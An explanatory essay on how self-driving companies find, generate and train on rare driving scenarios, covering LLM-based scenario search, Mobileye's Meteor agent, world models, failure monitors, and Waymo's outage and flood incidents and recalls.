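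Researchers can also search for rare scenes of any kind. Mao and colleagues used a language model to extract the elements of each scene from its written description, then scored each element by how rarely it occurred across datasets. The standard formula for such a score is log(N/n), where N is the number of scenes and n is the number that contain the element. With base-10 logarithms and a million scenes, an element found in 10 scenes scores 5, and one found in 100,000 scenes scores 1. But a car driving the wrong way is made up of common elements, a car and a road, so this method can miss it unless the description mentions the direction.

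For *nuReasoning*, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the difficulty of front-camera clips, and human experts checked every clip that scored at least 5 out of 10. They confirmed 82% of these as valid long-tail scenes. This figure doesn't show how many rare scenes the model missed, because the experts didn't check clips with lower scores.

Events that unfold over time are harder to find because a single image may not show them. Recognizing "a cyclist overtakes a bus that is pulling out", for example, requires knowing how both vehicles move. *SMc2f* (2026) describes a newer approach in which a language model translates the query into a short program. The program combines ready-made functions, such as one that finds vehicles changing lanes, and runs them on the recorded movements of all road users.

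In a 2026 contest, entrants' systems searched 1,000 driving recordings, each about 15 seconds long, for the moments and objects that matched each query. The system in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had the best balanced accuracy for individual moments, 77.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of matching moments that a system finds and the share of other moments that it correctly rejects, so random guessing scores 50%. On the contest's main score, which also requires following the right object, the best team reached 38.5 out of 100.

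Many errors came from language. The programs confused passing with overtaking, reversed who was in front of whom, or set limits so strict that nothing matched. Cao and colleagues corrected some of these by running each program on real recordings and giving the language model a summary of what the program had found.

A search with 77% accuracy can return mostly false matches when the event is rare. Suppose an event occupies one moment in 10,000, and a search finds 77% of the matching moments but also returns 23% of the others. In a million moments, it would find 77 of the 100 real matches and return about 230,000 false ones. Ranking the results lets engineers start with the closest matches, but a person or a second model still has to check them before they become training data.

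### Mobileye's Meteor

Mobileye announced Meteor in May 2026 as an agent, a program built on language models that carries out a series of steps by itself. Its archive covers millions of hours of driving. Each clip has embeddings, a description of about 120 words, and scores for properties such as visibility and rarity. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate the process with a detector that did badly on pedestrians whose legs were hidden:

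1. Meteor examines a failure and proposes a cause in words. Here the proposed cause was that the detector relied on seeing a head, torso and legs together, and so gave too little weight to people who were only partly visible.
2. It writes several queries for the archive, including "torso visible, no legs", "feet hidden by car hood" and "draped clothing person".
3. It ranks the matches, selects the most informative ones and runs the detector on them. If the average loss is significantly higher than the detector's usual loss, Meteor accepts the proposed cause. A failure that was due to one odd frame should not pass this test.
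4. It sends the matching examples to training. If the archive has too few, generative software makes more, for instance at night or in snow.

The third step tests whether the failure recurs, but it gives only weak evidence about the cause. Pedestrians with hidden legs are often near parked cars, and they may also be in shadow or far away, so the detector could do badly on all the matches because of the shadows. Engineers could test whether hidden legs contribute to the failure by covering the legs in pictures that the detector handles correctly and checking whether it then misses the people.

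The selection of matches may also be a problem, because Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't define "most informative". If Meteor tends to select pictures on which the detector does badly, the loss will be higher than usual whatever the cause. A random sample of correct matches would give a fairer test.

Mobileye's *Driving The Long Tail* gives no before-and-after safety figures, and neither does *Diagnosing the long tail*. Even one comparison would help, such as the share of pedestrians with hidden legs that the detector missed before and after the extra training. Meteor's design is plausible, but outsiders cannot judge its benefit without such data.

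### Training for the worst scenario

Meteor is the practical part of a method that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call scenario boosting. They developed the method because their argument about rare cases and noise implies that ordinary training learns the tail too slowly. Scenario boosting changes the quantity that training minimises. In the formulas below, θ is the model's weights, ℓ is its loss on one example, and E is an average.

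- Ordinary training: min over θ of E[ℓ], averaged over all examples
- Classical boosting, as they describe it: min over θ of max ℓ, the largest loss on any single example
- Scenario boosting: min over θ of max over s of E[ℓ], averaged over the examples in G(s)

Here s is a scenario described in words, and G(s) is a source of retrieved and generated examples of it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua present the method as a two-player game. Meteor searches for the scenario with the highest average loss, then training adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, and the two steps repeat.

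Classical boosting also works in rounds, each time giving more weight to the examples the model got wrong. Its weakness is mislabelled data. If someone has labelled a post as a pedestrian, a model that correctly classifies it as a post will always be marked wrong, and boosting will keep increasing that example's weight.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a million training pictures include 100 pictures of pedestrians with hidden legs, with an average loss of 0.9. Another picture is mislabelled and has a loss of 1. The rest have an average loss of 0.01. Further training then reduces the average loss on the hidden-leg pictures to 0.1 and leaves the other losses unchanged.

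| What training tries to minimise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss over all pictures | 0.01009 | 0.01001 |
| Largest loss on any picture | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Largest average loss in any scenario | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The first measure barely changes, and the mislabelled post keeps the second from changing at all. Only the third clearly reflects the improvement. The last figure holds if no other scenario now has a loss above 0.1.

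However, the third measure depends on how the company divides driving into scenarios. It equals the ordinary average if all driving counts as one scenario, and the largest single loss if every picture is its own scenario, in which case the mislabelled post dominates again. The formula also leaves out how often a scenario occurs and how much harm a failure would do. An aircraft on the road would get priority over a pedestrian behind a parked car if the model's loss on the aircraft were slightly higher. A company with limited time would want to weight scenarios by risk.

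Older theory supports concentrating on errors. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, 2016) analyses a method that draws half of its training examples at random and the other half mainly from those the model got wrong. In one artificial problem, a fraction ε of the examples is rare, and a small number α sets how weak the useful signal is. Ordinary training needs at least about 1/(αε) steps, while this method needs about 1/ε + 1/α. If α and ε are both 0.001, that is a million steps against 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

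They also showed that, under certain conditions, a few rare examples are enough for good performance on new ones, as long as the model gets all its training examples right. This part of their analysis assumes that every example has one correct label, but driving often allows several correct actions. They acknowledge that a single outlier can make it meaningless to minimize the largest loss.

### Three ways to make a scene

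If a search finds too few examples, engineers can edit a recording. They might paste an object into it, or reconstruct the scene in three dimensions and replay it from a slightly different path. Most of the scene stays real. The resized German cars in the lidar experiment described earlier are an example of such an edit. Reconstruction fails when the new path is too different from the recorded one, because the cameras didn't record what is there. Nvidia gives the example of a right turn at a junction where the recorded car drove straight on.

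A conventional simulator builds the whole scene from three-dimensional models and rules of motion. It tracks the exact position of every object, so the labels are correct, and it can simulate crashes without hurting anyone. But its images can look artificial, and its road users behave only as its programmers specified.

World models learn from recorded driving how scenes look and change. They can produce realistic video of a junction from an angle no camera recorded, or of an object the fleet has rarely encountered. Because the physics isn't explicitly programmed, the results may be wrong in ways that are hard to see.

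### M⁴World and the truck carrying trees

In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), mainly at the Chinese delivery company Meituan and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tested whether generated scenes can teach a detector to recognise a rare object. The object was a truck loaded with large trees, whose branches hide almost the whole vehicle from behind. They had found fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. At 20 miles per hour, that is at most about one sighting per million miles, as rare as the fallen motorcyclists in the earlier example.

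Their world model generates multi-camera video and matching lidar scans. Engineers set each object's position with a three-dimensional box and its appearance with words or a picture. To teach the model about the trucks, they trained a LoRA adapter for a few hundred steps. Half the training examples came from the few truck clips, and the other half came from ordinary driving to limit forgetting.

The adapted model then generated 500 ten-second clips of the trucks in different settings. Cheng and colleagues trained one detector on 50,000 real clips and another on the same clips plus the generated ones.

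| Training data | Tree-carrying trucks found (recall) | Ordinary detection (mean average precision) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| 50,000 real clips and 500 generated clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

The improvement is large, and ordinary detection held steady. But the test contained only 99 labelled boxes, of which the detector found one before and 69 after. Many of those boxes could show the same truck. The cameras record ten frames a second, so one truck in view for ten seconds could supply all 99 if people labelled every frame. Cheng and colleagues don't say how many trucks the test included or whether the boxes came from real video. If the boxes came from the same few clips that trained the generator, the result is weak evidence of how well the detector finds trucks with other trees on other roads.

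The experiment also lacks a comparison with simpler methods. Showing the detector the real truck clips many times, or pasting the trucks into other recordings, might have achieved part of the gain. The experiment tested only detection, and Cheng and colleagues leave closed-loop tests to future work.

The instructions that specify where each object should be in generated data also serve as its labels, so the labels are wrong when the generator fails to follow them. When Cheng and colleagues had a vision-language model check their generated videos, it found an object of the requested type in 90.6% of the boxes, compared with 95.4% in real videos. It judged that the objects matched their written descriptions 59.1% of the time, compared with 75.4% in real videos. The model's judgments are imperfect, since it also rejected many real objects, but the difference suggests that a company should check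 generated clips before training on them.

### Waymo's world model

In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a world model that builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model. It produces both camera and lidar data. Engineers can change how the car drives, rearrange the road and other road users, or describe a scene in words. Example scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a lion and a truck facing the wrong way.

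Waymo says it uses the model to prepare its driving system for rare situations and to test the system more rigorously before it encounters them on the road. Engineers can also replay a real event with a different decision, for instance to check whether the car could have safely gone ahead instead of yielding. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that the model would help the company expand to more places.

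Waymo's model can also convert ordinary dashcam or phone video into what Waymo's sensors would record, and the company showed conversions of footage from Norway, Utah and Death Valley. This could be especially useful for a cold start, because a company could in principle practise on local videos before its first car arrives. Waymo's announcement included no figures on how accurate the scenes were or how much they improved its driving.

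Another scene showed a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. About ten weeks later, on 20 April, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The recall covered both its fifth- and sixth-generation systems, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*.

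The recall documents described cars that detected a potentially impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slowed down but did not stop. More pictures of water would therefore not have been enough. The cars needed to learn what to do at that speed, which they could not learn from a still cul-de-sac. Being able to generate a flood evidently does not mean that a fleet has learned to handle one. Waymo temporarily tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on the software, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

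### Scenes that look right but behave wrongly

World models learn mostly from recordings in which nothing went wrong. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested how this affects their forecasts. The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings of real crashes and gave each world model the picture from about half a second before impact and the path the car then took. Vista and GEM, two established models, generated a crash in only 9% and 12% of the scenes.

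The videos looked plausible but did not show the crash. In one scene, where a van was crossing the car's path, Vista made the van disappear, and GEM stopped the car despite being instructed to keep it going. In other scenes, the car ahead pulled away or kept pace, so the gap never closed. *ReSim* (2025) had described the same tendency towards safe but inaccurate forecasts in models trained only on expert driving, and added risky driving from a simulator to correct it.

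A driving system that practises in such a world learns that driving at a van has no consequences. Zheng and colleagues also gave over-optimistic forecasts as the reason their model collapsed after reinforcement learning.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* addressed this bias by training a new model on roughly equal amounts of routine driving and accident video, with extra weight on the parts of the picture that contained other road users. The new model generated the crash in 86% of the scenes. The comparison is somewhat tilted in its favor, because its training included other videos from the same accident collection.

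The researchers then used the forecasts to choose between driving on and braking. In six trials, they drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model's forecasts led to the correct choice to brake in all 30 decisions, compared with 30% for Vista's. Before the dummy moved, the new model's forecasts led to unnecessary braking in 3 of 30 decisions.

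A company can run the same kind of check on its own generator by starting it shortly before events whose outcomes are known, including crashes, near misses and uneventful passes, and comparing the generated endings with the real ones. Standard video-quality scores can't replace this check, because a video in which the van disappears can still look realistic. The company should also measure whether objects move as instructed. When the researchers prescribed new sideways movements, generated vehicles moved about 96% as far as they should have and pedestrians about 84%, so a label marking a pedestrian's intended position would be slightly wrong.

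### Models that learn to recognise the generator

Generated pictures can contain faint patterns, such as unusually smooth textures, that people don't notice. If every generated clip shows a truck carrying a tree and almost no real clip does, a detector can learn to identify the truck by these patterns, which is another shortcut like copying the car ahead instead of reading the traffic light. The detector would then score well on generated test scenes and fail on the road.

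The M⁴World experiment had this risk because it added 500 generated clips of trucks to real clips that contained hardly any trucks. Part of the gain could be an artefact if the 99 test boxes came from generated video, but if they came from real video, the detector must have learned something about the trucks themselves.

The crash study included a good check for a similar problem. Its new model might have learned that dashcam footage from the accident collection always ends in a crash. The researchers tested it on 50 harmless clips from the same collection. It generated a crash in 8% of them, compared with 86% of the real crash scenes, so it was clearly responding to more than the look of the footage. With only 50 clips, though, the true false-crash rate could be between about 3% and 19%. Vista and GEM had a false-crash rate of 2%.

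The equivalent check for the trucks would be to generate ordinary scenes with the same software and count how often the detector reports a tree-carrying truck. Including these scenes in training would also remove the shortcut, because generated patterns would no longer predict the truck. The final test should use only real recordings that were not used to adapt the generator.

### Scenarios nobody has named

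A scene generator gives engineers more examples of what they ask for, but little help with situations they haven't thought of. Someone at Waymo thought to ask for an elephant. Volvo's engineers thought of large animals too, but if they had asked a generator for "a large animal in the road", it might have produced hundreds of moose and no hopping kangaroo.

Meteor reduces this problem because it starts from failures rather than from a list of ideas. But the failure has to be in the training data, and the agent has to be able to describe it in words. The maximum in scenario boosting is therefore taken only over the scenarios that Meteor has named, and may miss a worse one. Mobileye also excludes what it calls "black swans", combinations of rare conditions that are essentially unrepeatable. That is reasonable for training, but such events can still cause crashes.

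Generated traffic has a related weakness in a new city. A world model trained on American driving will probably make other drivers behave like Americans, even if an engineer requests a street in Melbourne. It is unlikely to generate Melbourne's hook turns unless the request mentions them.

A company can't prove that its list of scenarios is complete, but it can measure how much the list has missed. It writes the list before entering a city and later compares it with the failures that occur there. Suppose 12 of the first 40 failures fit none of the listed scenarios. The list then missed 30% of them, and the company should spend more time watching randomly chosen local recordings and less time producing variations of familiar scenes. It should repeat the comparison with each new group of failures, because a list will always fit the failures used to write it.

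### When to search, generate or record

Searching is usually the cheapest option, so it makes sense to first estimate how many examples the archive should contain. If an event occurs once per million miles on roads where it is possible, a company that has driven 200 million miles on such roads should have passed about 200 examples. The archive will have fewer if the cars' recording triggers did not save them all.

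- Search if the archive should contain at least a few dozen different examples.
- Send cars out if the event is common in the new city but missing from the archive, or if the system has to learn how local people behave.
- Generate if the event is rare everywhere and engineers know what it looks like, how it moves and what the car should do.
- Stage the event on a closed course if they do not know how it looks to the sensors or how it moves, and keep the car away from it where possible until they do.

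| Case | Where to get examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | Search | They are common, and a company with years of driving should have many recordings |
| Melbourne's hook turn | Record | A survey car can film many in a day, with the reactions of local drivers |
| Hopping kangaroos | Record, then generate | Engineers need real measurements of the movement before they can reproduce it |
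| Trucks carrying trees | Generate | Even a very large archive has only a few |
| Fallen motorcyclists | Stage with a dummy, then generate | Waiting for real accidents takes too long, and the response is known |

Whichever training method a company uses, it needs real examples for testing, and these are hardest to set aside when there are only a few. Every truck clip that Cheng and colleagues used to adapt their generator left one fewer for testing the detector. A company with four such clips should keep at least one truck out of the generator's training. Testing on a single truck can reveal a failure, although it cannot show that failures are rare.

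## What the car does when it meets something it has not learned

However many examples a company collects or generates, its cars will eventually meet something that none of them covered. The software then has to detect that its plan may be wrong and do something safe instead.

### Noticing unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution detection, which flags input unlike the training data, can work by comparing several models. For example, engineers train five copies of a planner from different random starting weights. The copies tend to agree on scenes like those in training, but nothing in the training forces them to agree on others. If all five put the car within 20 centimetres of the same spot three seconds from now, the software can carry on. If two steer left around an obstacle and three steer right, the plan is unreliable, and averaging the paths could send the car straight into the obstacle.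 Running five copies takes about five times the computing power of running one.

Another method measures how far a scene lies from the training data. The network turns each training scene into an embedding e, and engineers fit a probability distribution p(e) to these embeddings, usually a set of overlapping bell curves. The novelty score of a new scene is −log p(e), which is higher the farther the scene lies from every cluster of training scenes.

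The car can also look for conflicts between its sources of information, such as a map that shows an open lane where lidar detects a row of cones. This check needs no model of what is normal, but heavy rain scatters lidar's laser light and can cause conflicts on an ordinary street.

Recent results for driving are mixed. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested how well different monitors predict failures of VAD, an end-to-end planner, on the nuScenes recordings. A planned path counted as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path, or if it caused a collision that the human's path avoided. By this standard, VAD failed in 31% of the test frames. The table gives each monitor's AUROC, which is the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. Guessing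 scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

| What the monitor uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Novelty of the front-camera features | 0.50 |
| Novelty of the model's overhead view of the scene | 0.53 |
| The car's motion and route command | 0.75 |
| The planner's internal values | 0.84 |
| The car's motion, route command and planned path | 0.90 |
| All of the last two rows together | 0.89 |

The two novelty scores were practically useless, while the other monitors, which had trained on examples of VAD's failures, did much better. The best of them used no information from inside the planner. Novelty worked better for a second model, which draws lanes from camera images, scoring up to 0.73, but there too a monitor that used only the model's output did best, at 0.83.

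A monitor that scores 0.90 still misses many failures. When Advani and colleagues discarded the 20% of frames that the best monitor rated riskiest, VAD failed in 17% of the rest. Much of the score comes from recognising that turns are harder than straight roads. On sharp curves, where sideways errors of more than a metre were most common, the best score for those errors fell to about 0.70.

The tests were open-loop, and some of the "failures" may have been safe paths that the human driver didn't choose. A larger problem for a cold start is that the better monitors were trained on known failures from the same dataset, so they may be as unprepared for a new kind of failure as the planner is.

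### Why most alarms are false

Even a far better detector would raise mostly false alarms, because new scenes are so rare. Suppose that one scene in 100,000 is new, and that a detector catches 99% of new scenes and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary ones. In 10 million scenes, it would catch 99 of the 100 new ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 ordinary ones, so only about one alarm in 100 would be right.

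A car that meets a different scene every ten seconds and drives eight hours a day raises about three false alarms a day. A fleet of 4,000 such cars raises about 11,500 false alarms a day, along with 114 correct ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary scene in 100,000.

Engineers might require two detectors to agree. If their errors were independent, both would flag only one ordinary scene in a million, and about 90% of the joint alarms would be correct. In practice the errors are correlated, because rain that causes an error in one detector often causes one in the other.

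An alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100 can still be useful if the car responds to it mildly, for example by easing off the accelerator. Three false alarms a day are acceptable with that response, but not if the car stops in traffic each time.

### Why confident errors escape

A network that classifies objects usually divides 100% of its confidence among the classes it was trained on. It gives each class a raw score z and converts the scores to probabilities in proportion to e^z. If a network was trained only on deer, moose and dogs, and a kangaroo gets scores of 7, 2 and 1, the network labels it a deer with 99% confidence. The 99% means only that the kangaroo fits the deer class better than the moose or dog class.

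Comparing several models doesn't help if they all learned the same mistake. Five planners trained outside New York City will all turn right at a red light there, although the city generally prohibits it. The novelty score is low because the scene looks familiar, and the cameras, lidar and lane map do not contradict one another. RoCA's uncertainty estimate also misses the mistake, since it reflects only how familiar a scene looks.

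The car can also identify a hazard correctly but respond badly. Waymo's June recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), gives two reasons why cars drove at speed into freeway construction zones: they failed to recognise the zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A novelty alarm might help with the first problem but probably not the second.

### Slowing down, asking, stopping and staying away

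The mildest response is to slow down, which gives the sensors more time and shortens the distance the car needs to stop. With firm braking of 5 metres per second squared, a car stops in about 32 metres from 40 miles per hour and in 8 metres from 20. The trip takes slightly longer, and a car that slows sharply on a freeway may be hit from behind. Slowing is also the wrong response to a hazard the car should not enter at any speed.

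The next step is remote assistance. The company pays for staff and a data connection for this, and the car often has to wait, perhaps in the middle of a junction. The connection can also fail. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the autonomous vehicle researcher Bryant Walker Smith raises the possibility that the car's software rejects every suggestion the assistant makes.

If nobody can help in time, the car should reach a minimal risk condition somewhere suitable, such as a parking space, and not in a live traffic lane. For four years, Smith has pushed to add a minimum requirement to the definition of "minimal risk condition" in J3016, the industry standard for levels of driving automation. Robotaxis are supposed to be level 4, meaning they can reach a safe state without human help. Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in traffic, where a human driver would not, may belong in level 3, which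 relies on a person to take over.

When a car stops, other people have to deal with some of the consequences. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that San Francisco officials told CNN they frequently send police officers to help stalled robotaxis, and that Austin's leaders said Waymo cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. Stopping also endangers the passengers if the car is in rising water or on fire.

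The most severe response is to keep the whole fleet off certain roads, or all roads. The company loses fares and riders lose their transport, possibly when they need it most. Cars already on the road also have to drive back through whatever caused the pause. This response works best if it begins before the trouble starts, so it depends on a warning.

### The power cut of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Some Waymo cars turned on their hazard lights and stopped before junctions. Others stopped in the middle of junctions, and drivers had to swerve around them. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie asked Waymo's chief executive to take the cars off the streets. Waymo announced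 shortly after 7 p.m. that it was halting the service, and said on Sunday afternoon that its fleet was back on the road, according to Mission Local (2025).

The cars had learned to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go, as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. In this one, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Waymo acknowledged that the delayed answers added to the congestion.

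Waymo did not say how many cars stalled or how long they waited, so the 7,000 crossings don't give a success rate. Its account also doesn't mention a loss of communications, although the power cut disrupted cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

A remote assistance system can work well every day and then fail when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once every 50 hours and each request takes two minutes. That is 20 requests an hour, or 40 minutes of work, so five assistants would be idle most of the time. If a power cut then makes 300 cars request help within a few minutes, the five assistants have 600 minutes of work and the last car waits two hours. Those 300 requests add less than 0.2% to the year's total, so a company that plans for average demand would hardly notice them in its figures.

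The real delays can be longer because a stopped car creates new problems for the cars behind it. In pictures from that Saturday, Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Assistants who answer requests in the order they arrive may spend time on cars that cannot move until somebody frees the one in front.

Waymo began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with dark traffic lights "more decisively", with fewer requests for human confirmation. That should shorten the queue of requests, but it removes a human check where the standard rule, to treat the junction as a four-way stop, may not apply. During the outage police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car following that rule may drive off against an officer's signal. Failure to obey police hand signals was one reason for the fleet-wide recall in late 2026.

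Koopman thought regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Besides knocking out traffic signals, an earthquake could damage roads and cut off all communications, and without communications the cars could not get remote assistance.

### The Fourth of July crowds

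On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people watched the fireworks from San Francisco's waterfront. As they left, Waymo cars blocked intersections and held up some people behind them for over three hours, Entrepreneur reported, citing the New York Times. At least two Waymo cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one of the cars caught fire. A rider in one of the two said the car smelled of burning and then stalled at the next intersection. Staying in such a car to wait for instructions is a mistake.

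More remote assistants might not have helped much, since they cannot clear a crowd from a junction. Waymo could have sent fewer cars or closed the waterfront to them beforehand. Nobody could have predicted the substation fire, but the date of the fireworks and the usual size of the crowd were known in advance.

Rare events often affect many cars at once, and cars running identical software tend to make the same choice. If 300 cars fail independently, each blocks one street for a while and other drivers can go around it, but if they fail together in one district, they also block the detours and compete for the same assistants and tow trucks. Baidu had a similar problem in April 2026, when at least a hundred of its robotaxis stopped in traffic in a Chinese city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). A crash rate per million miles is a poor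 measure of this risk because it is the same whether failures are scattered or simultaneous.

### San Antonio: the car that saw the water

Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* reports that floods in Phoenix trapped Waymo cars with passengers inside in September 2025, and that one of the company's cars got caught in high water in San Antonio in early April 2026. Waymo had opened its San Antonio service that February. The company therefore had several warnings before the night of 20 April, when an empty car drove into a flooded road and the water carried it into Salado Creek. Retrieving it took most of a day.

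According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water and slowed down, but slowing down, the mildest response, was not enough.

Waymo restricted its fleet the same day, keeping cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Its safety board decided on 24 April to issue a recall. The company filed the recall of 3,791 vehicles on 30 April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, although NHTSA's letter in reply gives the date as 1 May.

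All the recalled cars had received the interim limits, but Waymo was still developing the full remedy. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), marked the full remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report describing it.

### Atlanta: the storm that came before the warning

Nine days after that letter, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. An empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on North Avenue and stalled with the water almost up to its headlights, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities* reported that Waymo said the flooding had started before the National Weather Service issued any warning or advisory. The interim limits depended partly on such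 alerts, though the company said it also used other information.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) described a second car, which drove Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the local newspaper, into water three times on one trip. The car first tried to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling into a church parking lot, but the lot was flooded and the car got stuck. A remote agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it entered a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for five to ten minutes and then drove out without help. Finally, under a bridge, it took the lane with deeper water, although Knudsen could see other cars getting through in the next lane. An agent reversed it again. The app estimated 54 minutes for roadside help. A human driver picked her up after about 20 minutes, and her commute, which usually takes 20 minutes, took two and a half hours in total.

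Waymo paused service in Atlanta and then, with more storms forecast, in Dallas, Houston, Austin and Nashville. San Antonio was also without service. The Atlanta pause lasted a week, and by the end of it Waymo had resumed service in every paused city, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, called the restart premature and said companies should first show that their cars can drive safely in bad weather. Her firm has an interest in such cases, but Waymo had not published test results that would address her criticism.

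### San Francisco: cars that stopped at the water

The next big test came on 18 November, when 2.31 inches of rain fell on downtown San Francisco, nearly as much as in an average November. Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but by the mayor's count at least five still got stranded on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Remote operators took half an hour to move one of them, with a passenger inside, into the right-hand lane. Waymo suspended its whole Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. and resumed it the next day.

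This time the main complaint was that cars stopped at water and blocked the road. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described them as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through it. One idled in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside. The reports don't establish whether the cars stopped because Waymo had overcorrected the San Antonio fault. Water may have disabled some of them, and the streets were probably slower than the road in San Antonio.

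Waymo paused the Bay Area service again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, this time before the storm's rain arrived. Lurie said the city had been talking with the company about the forecast for days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Waymo gave no reopening date but planned to restore service gradually as the weather improved. It is unclear whether the company has finished the full remedy for the April recall.

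### Restricting the domain or teaching the skill

The great advantage of restricting the operational design domain is speed. Waymo limited where its cars could drive on the day of the San Antonio accident, without needing new training data or a new model to test. This may be all a company needs for a hazard that is rare and can be forecast. The pause on 23 November avoided the need to recover cars from the water during the storm.

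The restriction depends on a timely warning, and it failed in Atlanta because the water came before the alert. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper there asked how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, which no weather service predicts. Partial restrictions also seem to have helped less than hoped, since cars from the reduced fleet in San Francisco still ended up in the water.

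A service that closes for every storm may be safe, but people cannot rely on it, and each closure cancels more trips as the fleet grows. In spring 2026 Waymo provided over half a million trips a week in about 11 cities, so a week's pause in an average city would cancel roughly 45,000 trips. Engadget noted that forecasters also expected an unusually strong El Niño winter.

Teaching the skill takes longer, and the hardware sets limits. Glen Chou, a researcher at Georgia Tech, told WSB-TV (*Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue*, 2026) that both people and cars like Waymo's struggle to judge how deep a puddle is. A rule to stop at all standing water would keep a car out of the creek but wouldn't prevent the traffic jam. Puddles are far more common than impassable floods, so most of those stops would be false alarms, as with the novelty detector.

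A good human driver uses other clues, such as a kerb that disappears under the water or a car ahead that gets through. Engineers could train a system to use these clues without a depth sensor. They could also teach it to turn onto a side street while one is still open, and to choose higher ground when it pulls over. Choosing higher ground needs little more than a map with elevations, and it might have kept Knudsen's car out of the church parking lot.

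Waymo was right to restrict its cars first, because it could not safely leave thousands of them on the road with a known fault while it developed a fix. But the restriction covers only floods that someone predicts. Cars that carry passengers where streets can flood within minutes also need to be able to stop before the water and get out of the way.

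## Judging readiness and checking that a fix has held

A company that removes the safety driver in a new city is claiming that its cars can drive there without a human to correct them, and can stop safely when they cannot continue. No single test can support that claim. Simulation covers many scenes but omits those nobody thought to simulate, and test drives on real streets include few rare events. The same difficulty arises whenever the company says a software update has fixed a failure.

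### Evidence for removing the safety driver

Engineers can estimate how a system will do in its next city by holding out a city where the company already drives. They remove every recording of Denver, for example, from the training data, retrain the model and test it on Denver's streets. The drop in performance is an estimate of the drop to expect in a new city. But each city counts as only one trial. If a model passes in all five held-out cities, the company can be 95% confident only that it would fail in fewer than about 45% of similar cities. The next city may also differ from the ones tested. If all five were in the southern United States, the tests would provide little evidence of how the model drives in snow.

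Closed-loop tests, in simulation or on a closed course, are good evidence only if their results match those on the road. A company can check this by recreating situations that its safety drivers encountered and comparing how often the car fails in the tests with how often it failed on the road.

Staged exposure means accepting more risk only as evidence accumulates. Waymo's sequence from manual driving to public service follows this principle, but completing a stage is weak evidence of safety if the company ends it on a fixed date. If a company wants to be 95% confident that its cars make a dangerous mistake less than once in 100,000 miles, the rule of three requires 300,000 miles without one. That takes 60 days for 50 cars averaging 100 miles a day each. If one mistake occurs on day 40, the company needs about 474,000 miles in total, or 95 days. It should decide beforehand which mistakes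 would send it back a stage, because it will be tempted to explain them away later.

A safety case brings the evidence together in a written argument. The main claim might be that the cars are safe enough to drive in central Melbourne with nobody at the wheel. It rests on smaller claims, each with its own evidence and a statement of what would disprove it.

| Claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
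|---|---|---|
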